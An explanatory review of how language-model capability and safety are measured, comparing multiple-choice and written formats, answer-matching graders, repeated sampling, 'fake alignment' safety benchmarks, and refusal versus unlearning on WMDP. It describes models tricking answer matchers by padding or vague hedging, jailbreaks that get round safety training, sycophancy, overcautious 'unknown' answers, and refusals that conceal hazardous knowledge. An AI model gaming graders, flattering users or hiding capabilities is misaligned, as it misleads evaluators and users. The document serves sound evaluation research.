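If the model's preference for the wording is the same in both cases, b/a is 1. Suppose a model asked to name a noble gas writes "helium" with probability 0.40 and "oganesson" with probability 0.0002. When it is asked for something that is not a noble gas, the probabilities are 0.004 and 0.000002. G/W is 100 for both answers, so the model should approve both with about 99% confidence, although it is 2,000 times more likely to write "helium" than "oganesson".

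Real models do not follow this rule exactly. Training can bring their probabilities and verdicts closer together, but that does not always improve their judgement. When *RankAlign* trained Gemma-2-2B's verdicts on word categories to follow its writing probabilities, the correlation between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the chance that the model rated a true statement above a false one fell from 97% to 93.5%.

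## Which format better reflects what a model can do

Suppose a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It correctly answers Oasis 1% of the time when it replies normally, 60% when it reasons in writing first, and 95% when it chooses from a list of four Manchester bands. Whether this invented model "can" answer the question depends on what you want to know.

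| What you want to know | Suitable test | Result, % |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model stored the fact? | Choosing from a list, or completing a passage that leads up to the answer | 95 |
| How well could it do with the best elicitation? | Writing the answer, with time to reason and help from prompting or training | 60 |
| How well does it do in ordinary use? | Writing the answer, asked in ordinary ways and more than once | 1 |

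The middle row is the model's latent capability. For a question q, this is the highest success rate that any permitted method of elicitation m achieves:

latent capability(q) = max over m of P(right answer | q, m)

Permitted methods can include better prompts, reasoning and training on other questions, but they must not supply the answer. This rules out showing the model a list that includes Oasis or training it on articles about the band's first gig. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a capability is latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs more training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The list of permitted methods specifies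 what counts as trying in practice.

Reliable success shows that a model has a capability, but a model that fails might do better with a method the testers did not use. Testers can therefore measure only a lower bound on latent capability.

### Stored but out of reach

The Boardwalk question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to that fact and had it either continue the text or answer a question. A model passed if more than half of its gradable replies were right on either task. To count as knowing the fact, it had to reach the same mark on four questions without the text. Two followed the order in which Wikipedia gives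 the fact, and two reversed it.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. Among models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

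Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model needed to pass only one of two tasks to count as storing a fact but all four questions to count as knowing it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time.

The reversed questions are more direct evidence about format. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. When given answer options, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions and had trouble only recalling it. The wrong options for reversed questions may also have been easier to rule out.

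### The case for giving options

The argument for testing models with options has three premises:

1. A model may have stored an answer that it cannot write.
2. If it has stored the answer, it will usually pick it from a list. If it has not, it will do no better than chance.
3. A program can mark a choice objectively, while a written answer needs a judgement.

If all three are true, multiple choice is the better test of what a model has stored.

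The evidence for the first premise is strong. Besides these results, Gekhman and colleagues found right answers inside models that almost never wrote them, and Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to judge invented facts before they could write them.

The second premise is much weaker. A model that has not stored the answer can still beat chance by elimination or by using clues in the list, and Raman and colleagues found that large reasoning models gain a lot from seeing the options. The invented model might pick Oasis only because it is the most famous name on the list. Testers can partly control for these effects by correcting for guessing and by running the same test with the question hidden, but neither method removes elimination that depends on the question.

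Models can also fail to pick an answer that they can write. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six difficult patient cases as both multiple-choice and open questions, keeping the patient, the image and the clinical question the same. Of the 42 pairs of results, 16 differed between formats. The model passed only the open question in ten of these and only the multiple-choice question in six. Six of those ten came from one case about a patient's neck, which all seven models passed as an open question but only one passed with options. The study therefore does not show that either format is harder overall. Some results might also have differed if the models had answered the same version twice.

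The third premise is true of the marking, once a program has found the chosen letter. But multiple choice moves the judgement to the writing of the test, where somebody has to decide which wrong answers to list, and the score depends on that decision.

### The case for written answers

The opposing argument starts from how people use models:

1. A test should resemble the use it is meant to predict.
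2. Most users ask questions without supplying options.
3. Options can give the answer away.
4. Software can now grade written answers accurately.

The first two premises are enough to decide which format better reflects what a model can do only if the goal is to predict ordinary use. A tester looking for hidden knowledge has a different goal, and some users do give the model options to choose from.

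Chandak and colleagues give a logical argument for written answers. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can always write it can also always choose it, by writing the answer and finding its match on the list. Someone who can always choose it may still be unable to write it, because they rely on the right answer being listed. A perfect written score is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a perfect multiple-choice score. When a question has many right answers, however, writing one can be easier than judging one. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure, by giving one more links than the other, but it can be hard to decide whether two given networks have the same structure. The argument also concerns perfect test-takers, and real models make mistakes.

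Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the answer by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. The last column below shows the results after the usual correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Blind guess, % | Right from options alone, % | Corrected for chance, % |
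|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 | 91 |

Some of the clues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine of the ten options end in the unit J/K, and the right one is 0 with no unit. In a biology question, the right option is much longer than the others.

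Attempts to improve benchmarks sometimes made this problem worse. GoldenSwag uses HellaSwag passages that were harder for models to complete from the endings alone, but the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. This made a lucky guess less likely but gave the classifier more information.

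These results prove that the clues exist, but not that models use them. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is also given the question may not need the clues.

### Comparing ways of grading

The fourth premise, that software can grade written answers, was much less plausible a few years ago. Chandak and colleagues tested it by comparing several methods with a trusted grading of the same model's written answers. They used Scott's π instead of plain agreement:

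π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

P_o is the share of answers on which two gradings agree, and m is the average share of answers they mark right. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and a useless grader marks every answer right. Then P_o is 0.70, but m is 0.85, P_e is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

The scores given earlier for Qwen2.5-7B on hard MATH problems, 0.43 for verification and 0.97 for answer matching, come from a wider comparison with rule-based marking.

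| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Option scoring, without showing the list | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Verification of each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against a reference answer | 0.98 |

Having the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. A grader with 1.7 billion parameters and the reference answer did better than one with 671 billion parameters and no answer. In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model chose correctly but wrote a wrong answer.

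MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of 198 difficult science questions) have answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies to each by hand, drawn from four models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Answer matchers, even small ones, agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer agreed less with the humans, and multiple choice agreed least. In more than 80% of the cases where strong judges disagreed with the humans, the judges had approved a wrong answer.

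The comparison is less fair to multiple choice than to the judges. It tests each method against whether the written answer was right. The matcher, the judge and the human all mark that same written answer, while multiple choice gives the model a different task in a fresh attempt. Even a second written attempt would not agree perfectly with the first. So the low π shows that multiple choice is a poor guide to what a model writes on a given question, but it doesn't show that it is a poor measure of stored knowledge.

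The human graders also had the reference answers, so they were doing answer matching themselves. If a reference answer is wrong, the humans and the matcher will probably make the same mistake.

Cost is no longer much of an objection to answer matching. Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than multiple choice, and with the smaller Llama 4 Scout it could cost less. Models tend to write longer replies when they are given options, which adds to the cost of multiple choice. They often solve the problem first and, if their answer is not on the list, try again or work through the options one at a time.

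### How graders go wrong

Older ways of marking written answers can be badly wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a program that accepted only exact matches rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, so it would have put accuracy at 48% instead of the true 82%. A looser rule, which looked for the reference answer inside the reply, rejected 19 right answers and accepted two wrong ones, which would have put accuracy at 70%. Language models used as markers may also mark the same answer differently from one run to the next.

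Chandak and colleagues did not test what happens when a model tries to fool the matcher. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told two models to pad their answers, to give several vague answers when unsure, or to put the right answer first and contradict it later. These tricks generally lowered the scores. But one of the four matchers, Gemma-2-2B, accepted far too many answers, including every answer on some parts of GPQA-Diamond, so a small matcher needs checking before use.

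The tricks also worked less often under right-or-wrong marking than under partial credit. When GPT-4.1 mini marked its own vague answers to non-mathematical GPQA questions, vagueness turned a fail into a pass in 4% of cases under right-or-wrong marking, but raised the mark in 35% of cases when the matcher could give partial credit. These figures are not quite comparable, because under partial credit even a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as a success. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and a model trained to score well with a particular matcher might find better tricks.

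Long pieces of work usually have no reference answer and are harder to grade. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted errors in a project that seven model graders had given an average of 95%. In one copy, the researchers removed an adjustment for latitude from the analysis but left it described in the project's paper. The average mark fell only to 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each gave that copy 77%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. One error in a large project may not deserve a heavy penalty, but full marks suggest the grader missed it.

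### Questions that need their options

Turning a multiple-choice test into a written one requires dropping questions that refer to their options, are too vague without them, or have several right answers when only one was listed.

Chandak and colleagues used a language model to cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. Two human graders then checked a sample of 800 and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had a single answer. On GPQA-Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions passed. Simple filters miss many of the questions that fail. Khatore and colleagues removed questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", but still kept all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions.

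Filtering also changes what a benchmark covers. In MMLU-Pro, it removed a much larger share of the law, psychology and history questions than of those in subjects with numerical answers. A score for written answers to the remaining questions is therefore comparable only with multiple-choice scores on the same questions, not with the original score. Answer matching is unsuitable for tasks such as translating, summarizing, or writing proofs or programs, because they have too many correct answers to list.

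### Does multiple choice still rank models correctly?

People often use benchmarks to decide which model is better, and multiple choice could do that well even if all its scores were too high. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) supports this. The researchers gave six models 150 news questions from one day, first with five answer options and then with none. The models ranked in the same order in both formats on the 850 pairs of answers the researchers could compare, whichever grader marked the written answers.

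Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on questions suited to both formats and found that the rankings changed when the models had to write their answers. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell in the MMLU-Pro rankings, and Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Some of the ranking changes were statistically significant, while switching between three answer matchers caused no significant changes. The researchers suggest that companies tune their commercial models for chat, which would help with written answers. Scores on GPQA-Diamond also dropped by more than 20 points across the models, leaving the best at about 60%.

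*EduArt* (2026) found even less stability. None of its 12 models kept a consistent rank across seven formats of art history question. GPT-5.5 was best at questions about positioning items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at selecting errors. But each format had its own questions, so some of the changes in rank may reflect the questions' content rather than their format.

These results do not necessarily conflict. Six models of very different ability can keep their order when the format changes, even if the same change would reorder 17 closely matched models. Multiple choice is probably good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but much less dependable for ranking models with similar scores. Chandak and colleagues also see a use for it as a check on answer matching, because a model that scores well only when another model grades its answers may be giving wrong answers that the grader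 accepts.

### Right once in a hundred tries

Asking for the same answer many times combines the two approaches. The model has to write the answer without help, but the tester can give credit for knowledge that rarely shows. If a model has a probability p of being right on each independent try, then over k tries

P(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(right every time) = p^k

The invented model wrote "Oasis" in 1% of its ordinary replies. In 100 tries, it would write "Oasis" at least once 63% of the time, but only one pair of tries in 10,000 would both be right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks, using two thresholds for p, the chance of a right answer on a single try. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable above the upper one, while a right answer between them may be luck.

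A model that is right once in 100 tries can be said to know the answer, but unreliably, only if it does better than guessing. Someone guessing a person's birthday at random has a 24% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. Oasis is also so famous that a model might name it 1% of the time for any club in Manchester. A tester could check this by asking about other clubs. If the model names Oasis just as often for those, its one right answer in 100 doesn't show that it knows anything about the Boardwalk. An obscure band that the model names only for the right club would be much better evidence.

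Repeated sampling turns writing an answer into choosing one, because the user still needs to know which of the model's 100 answers is right. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are right, and it checks them itself, accepting 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would keep 90 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 1% to 15%, a large improvement but still of little use to someone who wants one answer. A perfect outside checker, such as a program that tests whether code works, would find a right answer whenever the 100 tries included one, which would happen 63% of the time.

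Reasoning before answering seems to work differently from taking more tries. Calderon and colleagues found that models built to reason answered the same question more consistently when they reasoned first. If reasoning worked by adding variety, it should have made them less consistent.

Even a model that scores high on one try can be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the models had to write their answers. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries at a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The gap between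 these two scores was at least 7.6 points for every model and reached 80 points for the least consistent.

Some of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who plans to run a task unattended, and neither a single try nor the best of four shows it. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These rates do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries.

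## Safety questions asked in both formats

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and to answer sensitive questions with care. The examples in this safety training are mostly written replies, so a model may still choose an unsafe answer when a tester lists it beside a safe one. Showing the options usually raises a model's score on factual questions but has usually lowered it on safety questions.

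### Safe in writing, unsafe by choice

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) noted in *Fake Alignment* that models in published results averaged 94.9% on safety benchmarks with written answers but 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. Those benchmarks asked different questions, so the researchers wrote matched pairs that put the same question in both formats. In one pair, a user asks for permission to urinate anywhere in a park. The written version contains only this request. The multiple-choice version adds two replies, one that refuses and mentions a possible fine and one that cheerfully agrees, and asks the model to pick the better one. The pairs cover fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. The scores are all multiples of 1/75, which implies 75 pairs.

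To check that the 14 models could handle multiple choice at all, the researchers also asked them 100 ARC science questions in both formats.

| Questions | Model | Written answers, % | Multiple choice, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Average of 14 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| Safety | Average of 14 | 94.7 | 50.9 |
| Safety | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 96.0 |
| Safety | Claude | 98.7 | 85.3 |
| Safety | Baichuan2-13B | 100 | 45.3 |
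| Safety | MOSS-SFT | 94.7 | 10.7 |

They call the gap "fake alignment" and attribute it to mismatched generalisation, an idea from earlier research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). Pretraining gives a model many abilities, and safety training covers only some of the ways to use them. A model might therefore learn what a refusal sounds like without learning what makes an answer unsafe.

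Two measures combine the formats:

consistency score = share of questions on which the two verdicts agree

consistent safety score = share of questions on which both verdicts are "safe"

When a model writes almost no unsafe answers, these measures add little to its multiple-choice score. Baichuan2-13B passed every written question, so both measures must equal its multiple-choice score of 45.3%.

The multiple-choice scores also depend on a strict rule that a model passes a question only if it picks the safe reply in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a model that always answered A would score zero even if it didn't prefer harmful replies. If each pick were independent, a model that chose the safe reply 71% of the time would pass about half the questions. Wang and colleagues don't describe such a rule for the science questions.

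Models that scored low on multiple-choice safety questions mostly also scored low on multiple-choice science questions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the 14 models. General weakness at multiple choice could explain much of the difference between models, but it does not explain why the average fell so much further on safety questions.

The wording of the task may also have mattered. The models had to pick the "better" reply, and a helpful reply can look better than a refusal. In another test, they first judged whether each reply was safe and then picked the safer one. The average rose from 51% to 58%, and Baichuan2-7B went from 20% to 47%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 96% to 84%. This test changed both the criterion and the number of steps, so it cannot separate their effects.

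### Training on one format

Wang and colleagues also trained two of the weakest models to write the safe replies to the test questions. Both then scored 100% when answering in writing. ChatGLM2-6B's multiple-choice score rose from 17.3% to 29.3%, but MOSS-SFT's fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. Learning the written answers evidently did little to help the models choose the safe option. But memorising 75 replies is not much like real safety training, which uses far more varied examples.

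As a remedy, they trained five models on multiple-choice questions built from a separate set of more than 900 safety questions, each with a safe and a harmful reply. Almost all the models then had consistent safety scores above 80%, and ChatGLM2-6B gained 69 points. The gains remained when the test used a much plainer prompt.

The models could quickly learn to choose the intended reply, but they may have learned a shortcut. In both the training questions and the test, the safe replies came from well-behaved models and the harmful ones from jailbroken models. All five safe replies printed as examples begin with "I'm sorry". A model that learned to pick the apology would do well without understanding why the other reply was harmful. A fairer test would include safe replies that help the user and harmful replies that open with an apology.

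### Two more early benchmarks

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. The models replied to each request in writing, chose between a refusal and a harmful reply, and judged each of those replies safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated the written test with jailbreaks. The table gives failure rates for five of the models, so lower is safer.

| Model | Writing, % | Writing with jailbreaks, % | Choosing, % | Judging, % |
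|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.4 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.1 | 7.4 | 66.1 | 43.0 |

All 13 models failed more often at choosing and judging than at writing answers to plain requests. With jailbreaks, seven of them failed more often at writing than at choosing. Writing is therefore the safer format only for requests that resemble those in safety training.

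Some failures were refusals to choose an answer. Llama-2-13B failed 31.6% of the choice questions, but in 13.9% of cases it had declined to choose. Such refusals were much rarer in the four other models that Mou and colleagues checked. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the written test but very badly on the others.

The scores for choosing an answer were also unstable. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell from 66.1% to 23.4%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 6.5% to 24.7%. Llama-3-8B could evidently choose far better than its first score suggested.

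*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) reported what looks like the opposite result, that models' safety on multiple-choice questions correlates with their safety in written answers. The benchmark has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. For the comparison, the researchers rewrote 70 of the harder ones in two ways. One original question asks which of several methods will safely stop food drying out in a microwave. In the first rewrite, the user lists the same methods and asks which are good. In the second, the user just asks what to do. The researchers judged the written answers by hand.

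| Model | Multiple choice, % right | Written, methods listed, % safe | Written, nothing listed, % safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 60.0 | 64.3 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 54.3 | 60.0 | 81.4 |
| InternLM-7B | 50.0 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Llama2-Chinese-13B | 44.3 | 48.6 | 78.6 |
| Baichuan-13B | 22.9 | 38.6 | 75.7 |

Across the six models, multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores in the middle column and 0.91 with those in the last. This does not conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, because a correlation does not depend on how high the scores are overall. The models kept nearly the same order while scoring 13 to 53 points higher on open questions. Part of that difference arises because Zhang and colleagues picked only questions that at least one of the six models had got wrong as multiple choice.

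In the middle column, the models also wrote their answers, yet most scored within about six points of their multiple-choice results. The written format alone therefore did not make their answers safe. Their open answers were safer because, as the researchers observed, the models tended not to bring up the unsafe methods themselves.

### The 2026 comparison

The models in those three studies are long out of date. David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in its October 2026 version, repeats the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. It uses 220 questions, each posed with and without answer options. The safety questions cover social bias (from the BBQ benchmark), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. MMLU and some factual questions about AI serve as controls.

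Each model answered every question in each format twice, once directly and once through a procedure that gave the model the whole question in three calls and used a fourth to combine the answers. The procedure made almost no difference to the totals, so the table pools the results from both methods.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice, % | Written answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting it) | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 |
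| Bias | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Written answers scored higher on all three safety tests, but multiple choice scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU. Lucky guesses could account for about 6 points of that gap. Three MMLU questions also referred to options that were missing from the written version.

The sycophancy gap of 19.6 points varied widely between models.

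| Model | Resisted sycophancy, multiple choice, % | Resisted sycophancy, written, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 looks best on multiple choice, while Opus looks best when the models write their own answers. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.9 points is four answers out of 140 and could easily be noise. Opus's gap of 32.9 points is 46 answers, which chance is unlikely to explain. Opus helped build the testing software, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

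The smaller tests provide much weaker evidence. The TruthfulQA gap comes from 17 answers out of 300, on only 30 questions. The result for facts about AI appears to be zero, but with ten questions the 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

Grading is a bigger problem. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the written ones with separate instructions for each benchmark. A generally lenient judge would have raised the MMLU score too, but the judge could have been lenient only on safety questions. A language model audited 30 of the written bias answers and found no undeserved passes, but with so few answers, the true rate of undeserved passes could still be almost 10%, twice the bias gap. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures, not in the models' underlying safety.

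The formats may also reward different behavior. The sycophancy test counts a choice as sycophantic if it matches the user's view, even if the model would have held that view anyway. In a written answer, a model can set out both sides, and its score depends on whether the judge counts that as resisting sycophancy.

Gringras suggests that listing an answer as an option may make the model more likely to choose it. The multiple-choice version lists a sycophantic answer, whereas in the written version the model would have to produce one itself. The bias results suggest that listing a cautious option can have a similar effect. About four-fifths of the bias gap came from passages that contain the answer, where "unknown" is wrong. In a separate run on 300 BBQ questions, models chose "unknown" for 9.4% of such passages. An answer key marks these choices as failures, but they show excessive caution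 rather than prejudice.

Removing the answer options can lower measured safety. The main part of the study tested software that splits a question into subtasks and sends them to separate model calls. The software left the options out of nearly all the subtasks, although the last call still had to choose from the full list. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average. On 200 bias and TruthfulQA questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

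### Three explanations

If Wang and colleagues are right that fluent refusals hide unsafe dispositions, models that choose badly should also be easier to talk into harmful replies. Across the 13 models Mou and colleagues tested, however, the rank correlation between failing at choosing and failing under jailbreaks is −0.15, close to no relationship. Llama-3-8B was the worst at choosing and the second hardest to jailbreak. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest link, and resisting a jailbreak is only one sign of a safe disposition.

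The gap could also be an artefact of the tests. Letter preferences, refusals to choose, the word "better" and mismatched graders could all lower multiple-choice scores or raise written ones. Sycophancy tests are sensitive to small details. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), moving one formatting instruction within a written test shifted Llama-3.1-8B's result by about 5 points and left Qwen3-4B's essentially unchanged. The options offered also matter. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that some models that refuse in writing pick a harmful option when the list contains no refusal, and that several of them do so far less often when a refusal is added.

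The third explanation is that writing a safe reply and choosing one are different behaviours, and neither is the true measure of a model's safety. A model can refuse a request because it resembles those in its training, but to choose a reply it has to compare the options, and models often misjudge answers on harmless subjects too. The microwave questions fit this explanation well, since the models did worse whenever they had to assess someone else's suggestions. Poor choices would still matter, because some systems use models to pick an agent's next action or to screen other models' output.

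These explanations overlap, and comparing finished models cannot separate them. A better experiment would test the same model before and after safety training, on the same questions in both formats. It would also include harmless questions in both formats, swap the order of the options, and have people grade the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The main measurement would be

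difference in gains = (written score after − written score before) − (choice score after − choice score before)

Suppose safety training raises the written score from 60% to 95% and the choice score from 55% to 60%. The gains differ by 30 points. If the gains on harmless questions differ by 2 points, the other 28 are specific to safety. Further tests would be needed to interpret those 28 points.

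| Explanation | Effect of safety training on choices | What else the experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals hide unsafe dispositions | Small | Models that choose badly also write unsafe answers in unfamiliar settings |
| Test artefact | About as large as on writing, once the tester fixes the grading and options | The gap nearly disappears in finished models too |
| Two behaviours | Small, unless the training includes choices | Each score predicts behaviour on its own kind of task better than on the other |

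No published study seems to have done all of this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) comes close by tracking sycophancy through training with both two-option questions and requests for open-ended advice. But the two sets ask about different things, so a difference in results may not come from the format. *TSHA* (2026) tested vision-language models before and after training them to spot hazards in pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 26.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 10.4 on open ones from the same training, though the task was recognising hazards rather than refusing requests.

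*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers the closest parallel for refusals, though it compares two other kinds of answer, answering a question about an image and marking where something is in it. Before safety fine-tuning, the model it tested refused 78.0% of unsafe requests when answering questions but only 9.7% when locating objects, so refusal had largely failed to carry over from one kind of answer to the other. Fine-tuning closed the gap, raising the rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. Much of the improvement extended to a kind of image that the training did not cover, where refusals to locate objects rose from 4.9% to 68.9%.

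## Refusal training and knowledge removal

A refusal was usually scored as correct on the safety questions above. But testers use hazardous-knowledge questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and a refusal can hide what the model knows.

Developers have three main ways to keep such knowledge from users. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests, which can lower its score on written answers while it still picks the right multiple-choice options. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It can lower multiple-choice scores to chance, but a model can score at chance and still have the knowledge. Filtering removes documents on a subject from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns from them.

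### The WMDP benchmark

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which came out in March 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), and all of them are multiple choice, with one correct answer among four options.

The questions are a proxy because they ask about knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind but harmless enough to publish. A similar test for burglars might ask how a pin lock works, but not how to open a particular safe. A high score therefore shows that a model has useful background knowledge, but not that it could guide someone through an attack.

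Researchers usually take the most probable option as the model's choice. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) scores WMDP this way and treats accuracy as a sign of "whether the model has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also judges removal by accuracy on WMDP. *EvoMU* (2026) defines its forgetting score as 1 minus accuracy on the biology questions. A model that guesses at random would score about 0.75. Only a model that gets every question wrong can score 1, and to do that reliably it would have to know which option to avoid.

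### When refusals count as wrong answers

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of a test's questions but refuses half of the questions when they are open-ended, whether or not it knows the answer. If refusals count as wrong, the model scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. A model that never refuses but knows only 35% of the answers gets the same score. The table compares the two models, assuming that neither refuses to choose an option and that both guess when they don't know the answer.

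| Measure | Knows 70%, refuses half, % | Knows 35%, never refuses, % |
|---|---|---|
| Right written answers, refusals counted as wrong | 35 | 35 |
| Open questions refused | 50 | 0 |
| Right written answers among those given | 70 | 35 |
| Right option chosen out of four | 77.5 | 51.3 |

Leaving out the refusals recovers the 70% only because this model refuses at random. If it refused 50 of the 100 questions and knew the answers to all 50, it would get only 20 of the rest right, or 40%. If it refused all 30 questions it couldn't answer and 20 that it could, it would score 100% on the rest. An evaluator therefore has to report the refusal rate and how refusals affected the score. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better still.

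In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested four then-leading models on WMDP's chemistry questions. The models almost never refused to choose an option. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

| Model | Right options chosen, % | Open requests answered, % |
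|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 to 75 | 50 |
| o1 | 70 to 75 | 10 to 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 10 to 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 10 to 15 |

If refusals counted as wrong, o1 could score no more than about 15% on the open requests and would look far less knowledgeable than GPT-4o, even though their multiple-choice answers suggest that the two models knew about the same amount. But the wording changed along with the format. The questions were rewritten to sound more like real dangerous requests, and the classifier then selected the worst of them, so some of the extra refusals must come from the wording.

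A model that knows the answers but refuses to give them needs more protection than one that doesn't know them. If it refuses reliably, it may be safe to offer through a website, but its developer has to stop anyone from stealing it or training it to comply.

Bowen and colleagues also compared five Llama 3 models with versions they had trained to comply with harmful requests. Three of the five pairs show the pattern.

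| Model | Right options chosen, original → compliant, % | Open requests refused, % | Open requests answered correctly, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 52 | 80 → 8 | 18 → 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 → 64 | 46 → 8 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 → 66 | 64 → 21 | 15 → 23 |

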